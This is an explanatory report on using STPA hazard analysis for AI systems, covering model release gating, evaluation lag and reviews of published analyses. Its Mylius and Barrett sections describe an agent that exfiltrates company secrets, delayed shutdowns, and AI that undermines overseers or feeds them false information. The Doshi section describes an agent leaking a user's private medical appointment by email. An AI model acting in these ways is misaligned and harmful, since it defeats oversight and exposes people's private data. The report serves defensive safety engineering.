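| Wrong time or order | **UCA-10:** An order too late for the board to have the result when it decides | **UCA-13:** A new level that takes effect after the version needing it has entered public use | **UCA-16:** A suspension after the user has already obtained the help |
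| Wrong duration | Empty | **UCA-14:** A level that the team drops while the version needing it is still in use | **UCA-17:** A suspension that the team lifts while the user is still seeking such help |

The last column causes a problem. Every UCA must lead to a hazard, and leaving an account open does not push any version past its safeguards, so UCA-15 to UCA-17 don't lead to H-1. Leveson and Thomas treat an important UCA without a hazard as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete. They advise the analyst to identify the state the action produces and add it. For the developer, this gives:

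**H-2:** An account from which somebody is seeking help to hurt people has access to the model [L-1].

H-2 describes something the developer can end by closing the account, unlike a violent person opening an account, which the analyst rejected as a hazard in step one. The three UCAs can now be traced to a hazard, and inverting H-2 adds the constraint that no such account may keep its access. Step one was therefore unfinished, which is normal, since the handbook expects analysts to revise earlier steps based on what they find in later ones.

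### Why three cells are empty

Two of the empty cells are in the bottom row, under "approve a release" and "order an evaluation", because these actions have no duration. In the handbook's example, the flight crew can switch the brake unit off, and the analysis covers leaving it off too long under the separate command to switch it on. Likewise, how long an approved version stays in use is covered under "withdraw a version". If the analyst had named the evaluation team's action "run an evaluation", it would have a duration, and stopping the tests too soon would go in the cell. Instead, an evaluation that is too short to reveal a capability belongs under UCA-9.

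The cell for giving a suspension is empty because L-1 is the only loss. Suspending a harmless customer is unfair and may cost the company money, but it doesn't injure anyone. Adding a second loss for interrupted service would fill the cell.

An empty cell can also mean that the analyst gave up. Vernacchia (2024), in slides for a workshop on STAMP at MIT, recommends writing down why an action appears to present no hazard, and warns that it is easy to abandon such cells too quickly. In UCA-1, for example, holding a version back can prolong a hazard if the new version fixes a dangerous one already in use, though holding it back seemed harmless in step one. A reviewer can challenge a written reason such as "holding a version back injures nobody" and find the exception, but cannot do that with a blank cell.

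Each UCA then becomes a constraint on one controller. Inverting UCA-2 gives the rule that the release board must not approve a release when the new version's capabilities exceed those the developer designed its safeguards for. This is narrower than the system-level constraint SC-1 because it names who must do what. However, the board relies on an evaluation report because it can't observe capabilities directly, so a misleading report can lead it to break the rule unknowingly. In step four, the analyst looks for the ways this could happen.

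### Four places to look for causes

Leveson and Thomas distinguish two kinds of loss scenario. In the first, a controller issues an unsafe control action, and the analyst looks for the cause in the controller or its feedback. In the second, the controller may have issued the right command, but something goes wrong between the command and its effect, either on the control path or in the controlled process.

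A controller can go wrong because it breaks down physically, its rule for choosing actions is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. In one of the handbook's scenarios, pilots leave a faulty brake unit switched on because their procedures never told them to switch it off. In another, the unit wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped because the wheel speed briefly drops to zero during anti-skid operation. A common flaw is assuming that an earlier command worked. For example, the developer's safeguards team might send out a new filter and move on without any signal confirming that it is running.

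Feedback can be missing, late, wrong, or accurate but misleading. A sensor on a locked wheel correctly reports zero speed while the aircraft slides along the runway. In the developer's case, suppose misuse reports include only conversations the filter has flagged. If the filter misses a new kind of request, it will produce few reports, and the operations team may take the low number to mean that misuse is rare.

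On the control path, a command may arrive late, garbled or not at all, or the equipment may act without a command. For example, some of the company's servers might keep offering a version after the operations team withdraws it. In the controlled process, the command arrives but has too little effect. For example, an aircraft can keep sliding on a wet runway after the brakes grip its wheels, and a user can open another account after the operations team suspends the first.

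The STPA Handbook says the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "late evaluation" or "outdated filter". It compares such a list to an FMEA, in which the analyst considers one failure at a time. A scenario has to connect the factors to a UCA or a failed command and then to a hazard, because factors that look harmless on their own can be dangerous together. If a belief rests on bad feedback, the scenario must also explain why the feedback was bad, since nobody can fix it otherwise. To cover security, the analyst also asks at each point how an adversary could cause the same thing. For example, somebody who wanted a version released could alter its test results. Analysts of AI systems have also listed causes specific to AI, which supplement these four places.

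### Thomas's procedure for building scenarios

In step three, the analyst fills in a table and completes a sentence, but the handbook's step four relies more on the analyst's ingenuity. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) quotes Leveson's 2016 remark that finding loss scenarios is "the usual 'magic' one that creates the contents of a fault tree". Thomas wrote in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012) that STPA as a whole then had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. Users later told him that step three worked well and asked him to make step four more like it.

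Thomas's answer is a formal procedure, which he sets out more fully in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), presented at an MIT workshop, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025). The handbook's method works backward from an unsafe control action to its causes, while Thomas's works from the top down. The analyst writes a few broad scenarios that together cover the whole control loop, looks for solutions to each, and only then adds detail and looks for more specific solutions. If a broad solution removes the problem, the analyst may not need the detail.

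Each broad scenario specifies what goes into one part of the loop and what comes out, but not why. Thomas defines four classes of broad scenario, with set wording for each combination of class and the four UCA types, so the analyst can generate the scenarios almost mechanically. The scenarios for UCA-2, where the release board approves a version that exceeds its safeguards, are as follows.

| Class | Broad scenario for UCA-2 | A possible reason |
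|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The report correctly shows that the version exceeds its safeguards, and the board approves it | The board's members are also responsible for meeting release dates |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The version exceeds its safeguards, and the report does not show this | The evaluation left out the capability in question |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The board does not approve the version, and the operations team receives an approval | The release software treats silence as consent |
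| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The operations team receives no approval, and the version enters public use anyway | Staff open an internal trial to customers |

For classes 3 and 4, the analyst assumes that the board did the right thing and the UCA did not happen, then looks for ways the result could still be the same as if it had. An analyst who asked only why the board might decide badly would miss both classes.

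Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs during the descent shook the sensors enough to produce a brief touchdown signal. Engineers expected this, but it was not in the software's requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software engineers had also started the program early to spread the load on the processor, so it was running when the false signal came. It shut down the engines about 40 metres up, and the craft hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

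The UCA is that the computer disables the engines when the lander is in the air. In class 1, the touchdown signal correctly indicates that the lander is in the air, but the computer disables the engines anyway. This scenario suggests a requirement that the software must not shut down the engines unless a landing signal is active at that moment. Thomas reports that the real software lacked this requirement and that the safety assessment, which used failure-based methods, overlooked it.

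In class 2, the lander is in the air and the signal does not show it. The analyst has to look for causes with and without a failure. If the sensor has not failed, its output is correct for its input, so a touchdown signal means that vibration exceeded some level. The engineers can then ask what could make the legs vibrate that much before landing. Thomas lists the unfolding of the legs and the forces from the parachute. Possible solutions include ignoring very short signals, checking for touchdown only late in the descent, and using another instrument such as a radar altimeter.

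To add detail, an analyst can ask the people who know the system. Thomas says this took less than 15 minutes for a class in one real project. For more rigour, he offers a general model of a controller, which the analyst searches part by part: its responsibilities, its rule for deciding, its process model, the way it interprets information, its current mode of operation, and its other inputs. The search in class 1 ends at the edge of the controller. If the cause is a misleading input from elsewhere, the analyst looks for the source of that input in class 2.

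The lander example shows how STPA works, but the cause of the crash was already known, so the example doesn't show that an analyst would have found it beforehand. As evidence that STPA can find causes in advance, Thomas lists 14 applications from 2016 to 2024, in aviation, space, nuclear power, cars and software. He says each turned up important scenarios that people had overlooked, including flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification. Six of the 14 are MIT theses, and he took part in several others. His slides do not describe how anyone compared the results with those of the older procedure, and any second search might find something new. He acknowledges that STPA has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

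### A release on day 7

One class 2 scenario for the developer involves no mistake by anybody. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Every 7 days, the developer freezes a new version (stops changing it) and releases it the same day. The evaluation takes 10 days from the freeze and scores the version from 0 to 100 on how much it could help somebody make a poison. The safeguards are good enough for any score below 50, and the board approves a release if the latest finished evaluation gave a score below 50. Each version replaces the previous one and scores 15 points higher.

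| Day | What happens | Latest finished result | Version in use and its true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Evaluation of version 0 ends | Version 0: 30 | Version 1: 45 |
| 7 | Board approves version 2 | Version 0: 30 | Version 2: 60 |
| 10 | Evaluation of version 1 ends | Version 1: 45 | Version 2: 60 |
| 14 | Board approves version 3 | Version 1: 45 | Version 3: 75 |
| 17 | Evaluation of version 2 ends | Version 2: 60 | Version 3: 75 |
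| 21 | Board refuses version 4 | Version 2: 60 | Version 3: 75 |

On day 7 the board has a result of 30, which is below 50, so it approves version 2. That result belongs to version 0, and version 2 would score 60. UCA-2 has happened and the developer is in the hazardous state H-1. In the handbook's form, the scenario reads:

**Scenario 1 for UCA-2:** The board approves version 2 because the latest finished evaluation result is below the threshold. That result is for version 0, because an evaluation takes 10 days and the developer freezes and releases each version on the same day. Version 2 enters public use with capabilities that its safeguards don't cover [H-1].

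As in the reactor accident, a search for broken parts would find none. The evaluation team finished on schedule with accurate scores, the report reached the board, the board followed its rule, and the operations team released what the board had approved. The filters also work as specified for scores below 50.

Thomas's procedure leads to this scenario much as it leads to the lander's vibrating legs. In the broad version, version 2 exceeds its safeguards and the report does not show it. If nothing has failed, the report accurately describes whatever the team tested. So the analyst asks the staff how an accurate result could be below 50 when the version up for release is above 50. One answer is that the result is for a different version. Thomas reports outdated feedback among the causes found in real projects.

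The later rows of the table show a second scenario. The first result that shows a problem arrives on day 17, ten days after the hazard began, and it concerns a version that nobody has used since day 14. The operations team could reasonably treat it as an old problem and leave version 3 in use, which is UCA-4. On day 21 the board's rule finally works and the board refuses version 4, but version 3, which is more capable than version 2, stays in public use. The hazard ends only if somebody withdraws version 3 or strengthens its safeguards.

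### Choosing a fix

Two obvious remedies are to test faster and to release less often. Let E be the number of days an evaluation takes, P the number of days between releases, and W the number of days the developer waits between freezing a version and releasing it. As long as W is no greater than E, the latest finished result at each release is k versions old, where

k = (E − W) / P, rounded up to a whole number.

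With E = 10, P = 7 and W = 0, the division gives 1.43, so the board is always two versions behind. Releasing every 14 days gives 0.71, which still leaves the board one version behind, as does cutting the evaluation to a single day. If the developer releases a version on the day it freezes it, the board cannot have that version's result by then. To keep the board up to date, the developer has to hold each frozen version until its evaluation ends, which makes W at least as long as E.

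The developer can hold each version for 10 days after its freeze and still release one every 7 days. Successive evaluations would overlap by 3 days, as they already do. Customers would get every improvement 10 days later. The analysis does not include this delay, but managers would probably raise it immediately.

Thomas points out that a feedback problem can be solved without changing the feedback. The developer could keep its schedule and change the board's rule to allow for the delay. If no version scores more than 15 points above the previous one, a result two versions old could be 30 points too low, so the board should approve only when the latest result is below 20. On day 7 it would have seen 30 and refused version 2. But this rule depends on the 15-point limit, which one unusually successful round of training could exceed. Holding a version until it has its own result requires no assumption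 about how fast capabilities grow. Stricter safeguards would also make the delay matter less.

### Requirements that can be tested

Suppose the developer decides to hold each version until its evaluation ends. No one could check the constraint the analyst derived from UCA-2, because it referred to what the version could really do. Using the scenario, the analyst can write requirements that refer to things people can observe.

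| Requirement | How to test it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **R-1:** The release board must not approve a version without a finished evaluation of that same version with a score below 50 | Compare the version numbers and dates on every approval with those on the evaluation report | Any approval without a matching earlier report |
| **R-2:** The version that the operations team releases must be identical to the one that the evaluation team tested | Compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of files | Any difference |
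| **R-3:** Within 24 hours of a result of 50 or more, the operations team must withdraw that version and every later one that has no finished result below 50 | Send the team an invented result without warning and time the response | Any such version still in use after 24 hours |

The developer can already check R-1 against its own records. The current process violates it at every release, including those that did no harm because the version happened to be below the threshold. R-2 covers small changes that staff make after the freeze, which would otherwise recreate the mismatch on a smaller scale. R-3 prevents the mistake of day 17, because version 3 would be withdrawn along with version 2 unless it had a satisfactory test result of its own. R-3 remains useful after the developer adopts R-1, since a later test may find something that the first one missed.

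Thomas argues in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* that a formal analysis can produce requirements precise enough for a computer to execute. R-1 is such a requirement, so the release software could refuse to publish a version unless the number on the report matches, the evaluation has ended and the score is below 50. This check would also block the class 3 and class 4 scenarios, in which a version reaches the public without the board's approval. But it would be a new controller, so the analyst would have to add it to the control structure and repeat step three for it. One question would be who can override it when a release is urgent.

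The hazard could occur even if people meet every requirement, so the developer should also check the assumptions behind the requirements. R-1 works only if the score reflects what the version can do, the threshold matches what the safeguards can handle, and the version does not become more capable in use. The developer can test the first assumption by evaluating some released versions again with different or longer tests. If a version that scored 40 at release later scores 55, R-1 was met but SC-1 was violated. The analyst should then go back to UCA-9, the evaluation that leaves out a dangerous capability. To test the second assumption, staff could try to get past the filters using a version that scores just under 50. To test the third, they could repeat the evaluation with the customers' tools connected.

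Leveson and Thomas also use loss scenarios to choose leading indicators, which are signs that risk is rising before any accident. For this scenario the developer could track the days between the end of each evaluation and the approval, the number of overrides, and the length of the evaluations. Evaluation length is particularly important because the wait has to be at least as long as the evaluation. If evaluations grew from 10 days to 14 while the release calendar still allowed 10, staff would have to delay each release by 4 days, shorten the tests or ask for an exception to R-1.

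## What published analyses of AI systems found

The developer in the example is invented and has only the flaws the example needed. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and engineers published at least six analyses that applied STPA, or parts of it, to other AI systems. These systems, some real and some hypothetical, include an alarm on a hospital ward, warehouse robots and a system at a city's welfare office.

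### Where the unsafe control actions were

Rismani and colleagues published the largest set of results. They carried out nine analyses, using three boundaries for each of three systems. Rismani, a researcher at McGill University, spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three analyses of the image generators. The group reports the number of unsafe control actions for seven of the nine analyses.

| System | Part analysed | UCAs | What they mostly concerned |
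|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Collecting and processing data | 9 | Choosing and labelling patient records |
| Sepsis alarm | Building and evaluating the model | 12 | Choosing features, tuning the model, simulating its use |
| Sepsis alarm | Use on the ward | 12 | Ordering tests, prescribing drugs, raising alarms |
| Insulin pump | Setting and delivering doses | 17 | Too much or too little insulin |
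| Insulin pump | Designing the algorithm | Not stated | Choosing what the algorithm learns from and aims for |
| Insulin pump | Caring for the patient | Not stated | Prescribing the pump, and stepping in when it goes wrong |
| Image generators | Preparing training data | 22 | Requirements that pass between two teams |
| Image generators | Combining models into a product | 16 | Filter settings and late requirements |
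| Image generators | Making a storyboard | 9 | The client's brief and the artist's prompts |

The seven figures add up to 97, but the total does not measure danger because it depends on which control actions the analyst examines and how finely she divides them. Rismani drew six control actions for the image generators' training data and examined four.

The 17 entries for the insulin pump's operation all concern dosing faults, not social or ethical harms. Rismani and colleagues list seven causes of these faults, including a broken glucose monitor, a monitor that takes readings at the wrong frequency, and a badly designed reward, which is the score the algorithm learns to maximise. Most of these causes are single factors, whereas a full scenario would, for example, connect the wrong reading frequency to a particular dose at a particular time.

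One hazard in the analysis of the sepsis alarm is a training set containing measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected an infection. A model trained on such data could score well in testing by predicting infection where doctors already suspected it, but it would not help a doctor who did not yet suspect one.

For the image generators, the main problem was the relationship between the responsible-AI team, which sets the requirements for data and filters, and the product team, which builds the product. Rismani and colleagues write that the responsible-AI team may have too many reviews to finish in time, and that the product team may not explain what the product is for until late in the project. The product team then goes ahead with default or outdated filters. A finished product contains at least three models, because it needs one classifier for prompts and another for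 images as well as the image generator. In one scenario the team reuses thresholds set for a different purpose, and in another it gets no feedback from the image classifier. The invented developer has similar gaps, since its filters are tuned for an older version and misuse reports never reach its safeguards team.

The analysts also found that filters built around English words could affect how the language changes, a hazard they believed nobody had described before. They identified it by following the handbook's steps without adapting them to social harms, so analysts can use the steps to find such harms if their list of losses includes them.

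*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses warehouse robots that carry stock at up to 2 metres per second among people who are working. A neural network detects the people by combining data from a laser scanner and a camera. The robots are more like the insulin pump than the image generators, because a program decides and a machine acts within a fraction of a second. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the analysis at an MIT workshop. He lists three losses, three hazards, nine unsafe control actions and a selection of nine causes.

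In several of his scenarios, no part fails. In one, 50 robots operate on a system designed for 20, and the delay before a robot reacts grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At top speed, a robot then travels 36 centimetres before reacting, up from about 4. In another, new lighting reduces the network's accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without setting off an alarm. He does not say in the slides whether these figures come from measurements.

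Negri starts by assuming a design that cannot detect unfamiliar inputs or a gradual loss of accuracy, adjust speed to the level of risk, show the operator live performance data, or guarantee that a stop command arrives. Several of the nine causes follow directly from these gaps. The analysis therefore shows how each gap could lead to an injury, but it doesn't show that STPA would have found the gaps if nobody had listed them first.

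### The PHASE guideline

After comparing STPA with FMEA on image generators, Rismani and colleagues turned what they had learned into PHASE, a guideline for people who build machine-learning products and have no background in safety engineering. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes what analysts look for in each.

In steps one and two, analysts use the three kinds of loss, the process boundaries and the changeable roles of AI components described earlier. Step three keeps the handbook's four questions. Its examples include technical malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and communication breakdowns. Step four adds a type of scenario that Rismani and colleagues consider unique to AI, in which a system's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use, and its safeguards do not keep up.

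The hypothetical developer's day-7 release belongs to that class, and the handbook's ordinary steps were enough to find it. An explicit prompt may still help an analyst who would otherwise assume the model doesn't change.

To keep a first attempt manageable, PHASE suggests four to six losses (never more than ten), two to six hazards, and a first diagram with four or five control actions. Each unsafe control action should lead to two to five scenarios. The guideline does not cover the last step, turning scenarios into requirements.

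The worked example is a trial in which the judge uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. One unsafe control action is that the judge enters incorrect information, and the linked hazard is that the judge misuses the system, which adds almost nothing. A defendant facing a longer sentence because of a wrong score would be closer to what Leveson and Thomas mean by a hazard. A reader who copied this example would learn to fill in the table but could miss the link to a loss. The scenarios are more useful, including one in which the program gives the judge no feedback on the quality of the data.

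Rismani and colleagues taught an early version of PHASE to students on a graduate ethics course and presented it at workshops, then revised it based on comments. They report that the comments helped, but not whether the students found more hazards with PHASE than without it. They acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI, and that diagrams of control and feedback leave out much of how people collaborate and influence one another. Because the analyst's own values affect the result, they recommend that several people do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

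### Agents inside an organisation

Unlike those three systems, the one analysed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is an agent, which a company developing frontier models uses in its own research. The scenario comes from Korbak and colleagues, who sketched a safety case for it earlier that year. The agent writes code and runs experiments using the company's secrets, and the company does not know whether to trust it. Researchers use "AI control" to mean safeguards against this problem that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. Leveson uses "control" much more broadly.

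Mylius lists 14 entities, including the employee who uses the agent, the team that maintains the safeguards, a human auditor, programs that monitor the agent's work, and the internet, which he places outside the system boundary. All six losses he lists fall on the company: stolen intellectual property, lost research productivity, damage to its reputation, financial loss, legal violations and lost operating capacity. He notes that a full analysis might also consider other parties' losses, such as harm to national security.

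He then pursues only one of the 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. His control actions are numbered up to at least 24, and he shows how four of them could be unsafe. He picks four of the resulting unsafe control actions, for variety rather than importance, and writes one loss scenario for each.

- Staff detect an attempt to take data but delay the shutdown, because the company wants to finish important research. The security staff do not have the authority to insist.
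- A safeguard does not fully work because of a software bug, and no signal tells anybody.
- A human auditor wrongly approves the agent's work, and nobody gives it a second check.
- The agent has wider access to files than its task requires, because the designers assumed that it would use the access only for its work.

The first scenario closely resembles the invented developer's UCA-6, in which the operations team withdraws a version too late. Mylius adds an organisational reason that even thorough testing of the agent would not reveal. The third scenario depends on both a technical and a human weakness.

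Mylius takes the 18 hazards from a threat model (a description of the ways an adversary or a system could cause harm) that he assumes somebody has already produced, rather than deriving them with STPA. The list is about twice as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend. The four hazards he prints each describe something the agent does, such as transmitting data or opening a communication channel. Leveson and Thomas would probably treat these actions as ways of reaching a single state, in which people outside the company have access to its secrets.

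Mylius suggests that companies use such scenarios to check their safety cases for gaps. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so Mylius's additions to it are weak evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. He acknowledges that another systematic method might produce the same causes. He also leaves out everything before the company deploys the agent, including the work of the team that tests the safeguards by attacking them.

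Barrett and four colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to write a list that would help with many systems. Their paper, published in December 2025, came out of an AI governance taskforce run by the organisation Arcadia Impact. They observe that people mean very different things by losing control of AI. Some fear that a very powerful system will suddenly escape from a laboratory, and others that society will slowly become more dependent on AI. Loss of control can also be active, when an AI undermines the people overseeing it, or passive, when people stop exercising real oversight.

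STPA can describe both passive and active loss of control. In a passive loss, the controller stops giving commands that would still work, so the cause lies with the controller. In an active loss, the controller's correct command may have no effect, or an AI may give the controller false feedback that leads to a wrong command.

Barrett and colleagues' main result is a table of AI-related causes that analysts can use as prompts in step four. It covers the simplest kind of loop, with a person as the controller and an AI somewhere in the process, during normal operation. The causes follow the parts of the loop: the controller's rule for choosing actions, the controller's process model, the controlled process, the channels that carry commands and feedback, and delays. For example, analysts following the handbook look for a wrong process model, and the table lists AI-related reasons why it might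 be wrong. They also discuss how small losses of control can accumulate until control is gone.

They exclude a good deal:

- several AI agents in one system;
- AI systems that improve themselves or change their own training;
- systems in which no single controller exists;
- controllers made up of people and AI together.

The last exclusion covers Mylius's scenario, in which human staff and AI monitors supervise the agent together. The table also doesn't address whether an AI's goals match what people want (alignment) or whether companies should build more capable systems at all. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody can yet have evidence on whether the approach would work for an AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability.

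A worked example applies the table to a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. It follows the handbook from boundary, losses and hazards to unsafe control actions, then sorts the scenarios by whether the cause lies in the controller, the process, or the channels between them. The same people wrote the table and the example, so the example does not show whether the prompts would help an analyst who had not written them.

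### Rules that a program can enforce

Some of Mylius's scenarios call for changes to a company, such as giving the security staff more authority. Others call for limits on what an agent can do, which a program can enforce. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to derive such limits from a hazard analysis.

Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to coworkers. Each tool works correctly, and the harm comes from using them together. Doshi and colleagues do not want to rely on a second AI model to check the emails, because it would only make leaks less likely and might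 block harmless messages.

They list the people with a stake in the system, turn what each of them values into losses, look for behaviour that could cause those losses, and choose which ones to prevent. This gives two requirements. Emails must contain only essential details and no private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. They then rewrite both requirements so that a program can check them:

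- The details of an event are private from anyone not invited to it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude whatever is private from its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

A program outside the agent would check each tool use before it happens. It could block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues want to reserve confirmations for cases where a loss is possible, because people who receive too many requests stop paying attention.

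Doshi and colleagues tested these rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its software searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length for a violation. Without the rules, it soon found sequences in which private data leaked by email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This guarantee covers only the formal model and holds only if the labels that mark data as private are correct. Doshi and colleagues propose that tool makers supply the labels through an extended version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

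Doshi and colleagues also use a much shorter version of STPA, which has no control structure and omits the four questions about each control action. They mention that the agent might move an important meeting or delete an event by mistake, but neither of their requirements addresses these mistakes. If they had asked when "change an event" would be unsafe, these mistakes would have been among the first answers. Their paper is an early proposal of a few pages, and they offer the two requirements only as an illustration, but a developer who followed the shorter procedure could miss the same cases.

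A machine is also meant to enforce Negri's eight requirements, but they set numerical targets. For example, when the system detects unfamiliar inputs or worn sensors, the robot must slow to half a metre per second or less within 2 seconds. To meet the requirements, Negri proposes adding a layer of control, called a supervisor, between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It would watch for problems, predict what may happen next, and choose from several levels of response, whereas the old design could only carry on or make an emergency stop.

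A numerical target can be weaker than the constraint it is meant to enforce. The robots must stay further than their braking distance from people at all times, but the detection target requires only 98 per cent coverage over 50,000 test scenarios, so the network could miss the danger in 1,000 of them and still pass. Negri says the existing design meets this requirement and the one on stopping time (100 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases), but his own scenarios include accuracy of 91.7 per cent and delays above 100 milliseconds.

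A supervisor can itself create hazards, for instance by stopping a robot where it blocks a walkway. Negri therefore requires at least 95 per cent of interventions to succeed and fewer than 2 per cent to cause a new hazard. Doshi and colleagues set no such requirement for their enforcement program, although it could also block a message that somebody needed. Negri says that the new design satisfies all eight requirements, but this describes the design on paper. In March 2026 simulation work was under way, and the company had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a longer trial with 120.

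### Maps drawn with outsiders

Rismani and colleagues based their control structures on publications and conversations with people who build or use the systems, and Mylius based his on a published scenario. Citizens' advocates and other outsiders may see different parts of a system. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Delft University of Technology asked such people to help model the control structure, which is step two of STPA.

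The researchers chose Avola from the 18 systems in use on an unnamed Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that a government uses. Avola helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Some people would not call it AI, because it applies rules that its makers wrote from the text of the law and does not learn from data.

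Eight people took part in the study: four city staff, two people from the office of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city), and two from civil society organisations. Six attended three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map, based mostly on the register, and 11 questions to help them correct it. The researchers then combined the six corrected maps into one.

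City staff added the political bodies above the system to the map, starting with the aldermen who commission both Avola and the register. Civil society staff added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts, which the register did not mention. They also asked what the incident reports contained and what happened to them. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human contact on the map, and another said that their work started from people rather than systems.

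The researchers carried out steps three and four themselves and published four loss scenarios, which trace one wrong decision through the city's institutions. In these scenarios, a citizen's record is out of date and Avola recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because the program "implements the law", and may have to justify any disagreement in writing. The citizen's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. Nobody counts errors across cases, so nobody asks the developer to correct the program. The citizen then turns to the ombudsman, who finds that the city's documents mention legal tests but do not describe them. The same evidence would be missing in a lawsuit.

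One part of this chain has documentary support. The city let the researchers read its internal assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. Under measures of error, somebody had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The register shows only that the city carried out an assessment. Other parts remain conjecture because the participants included no caseworkers, welfare applicants or developers, so none of them could say from experience whether caseworkers feel pressure to agree with Avola.

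Some of the unsafe control actions are also loosely written. "Ombudsman unable to respond to citizen complaint" describes a result, so an engineer could not tell which action to change. The workshops contributed most to the map, where participants identified gaps that the register did not show.

### Inside access and later incidents

Three of the six analyses drew on some access to the people or organisations behind the system.

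| Analysis | Access | State of the system at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Developers of the sepsis alarm, researchers on insulin dosing, interviews with people who build or use image generators | Alarm running without doctors acting on it; pump algorithm in research; image generators in public use |
| Mylius | None; a published scenario | Hypothetical |
| Barrett and colleagues | None; a general loop and an example | Hypothetical |
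| de Troya and colleagues | City staff and an internal assessment, but not the developer | In use |
| Doshi and colleagues | None; an example of their own | Hypothetical |
| Negri | Works for the company | Supervisor proposed, pilot not yet scheduled |

Only Negri belongs to the organisation whose system he analysed, and his slides describe a design he proposes to build. None of the six analyses studies a company that trains general-purpose models from the inside. The image-generator case comes closest, but it covers such products in general, and Rismani relied on a published description of a single model for how training data is prepared. The analysts are not fully independent of one another. Roel Dobbe of Delft co-wrote both the PHASE paper and the Avola study, and Mylius shared his experience of STPA with Barrett and colleagues.

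None of the six published sets of results includes a check against later incidents. For most, this was impossible because the system was hypothetical or not yet in full use. The exceptions are Avola and the image generators. The city's assessment gave no error figures for Avola, so there was little to compare with the four scenarios. For the image generators, Rismani compared her hazards with the existing literature and asked experts about them, which can show that an analysis finds problems people already know about. Testing whether it also anticipates new ones would require matching the 47 unsafe control actions on her three lists against later incidents and counting the incidents that no entry covers.

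## Checking an analysis for quality, completeness and cost

When there is no record of later incidents to compare an STPA with, a director, regulator or customer has to judge it from the documents and from conversations with the people who wrote them.

### Errors a reader can see

A reader can spot signs of the common errors without knowing the system well. The table gives five, with example entries that a careless analyst at the invented developer might have written.

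| Error | What it looks like | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard written as a component failure | "The misuse filter stops working" | Could people get hurt while this part works as specified? |
| Unsafe control action with no context | "The operations team withdraws a version" | When would this be the right thing to do? |
| Control structure copied from the organisation chart | Boxes named after departments, lines without labels, no deployed model at the bottom | What can each box order, and what does the order act on? |
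| Missing feedback | A command going down and nothing coming back up | How would the controller find out that the situation had changed? |
| Scenario that stops at human error | "The evaluator made a mistake" | Why did the choice look right to the evaluator? |

A badly written hazard does the most damage to an analysis, because every later entry traces back to it. Verbs such as "fails" and "breaks" are usually a sign of one, because they name a cause. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes Google's analysis of the system that puts road closures on Google Maps. The hazard in that analysis is that the map does not match the closures reported by its outside sources. This wording names no cause, and the flaw the analysts later found did not involve a breakdown.

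If an entry leaves out the context, the constraint derived from it will too. Going back to an earlier version of a program is the usual remedy for a bad release, so engineers could not accept the constraint "do not go back to an earlier version". Klein and colleagues add the missing condition that going back is unsafe if the earlier version no longer works with the rest of the system.

An organisation chart can't serve as a control structure, because it leaves out the software and the commands that each group can give. A data-flow diagram has a similar problem. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* explains that such a diagram shows data moving between programs, but not which program controls which, or whether an arrow carries a command or feedback. One example in the article has 33 boxes, while a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15. In a control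 structure with only four, the engineers saw at once that a controller lacked information it needed. Holthaus also found it hard to teach the right level of detail, even in a two-day workshop solely on drawing control structures, so a reviewer should look closely at a beginner's drawing.

Google's engineers describe a case of missing feedback in an article for USENIX, a computing association. One of their programs reduces the computing capacity reserved for a service when the service does not use it all. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and calculated a cut to match. The designers had made the program wait several weeks before applying a cut so that somebody could object, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a significant outage. The waiting period would look like a safeguard in a document, but a reviewer checking the control diagram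 would have found no arrow from the pending cut to a person.

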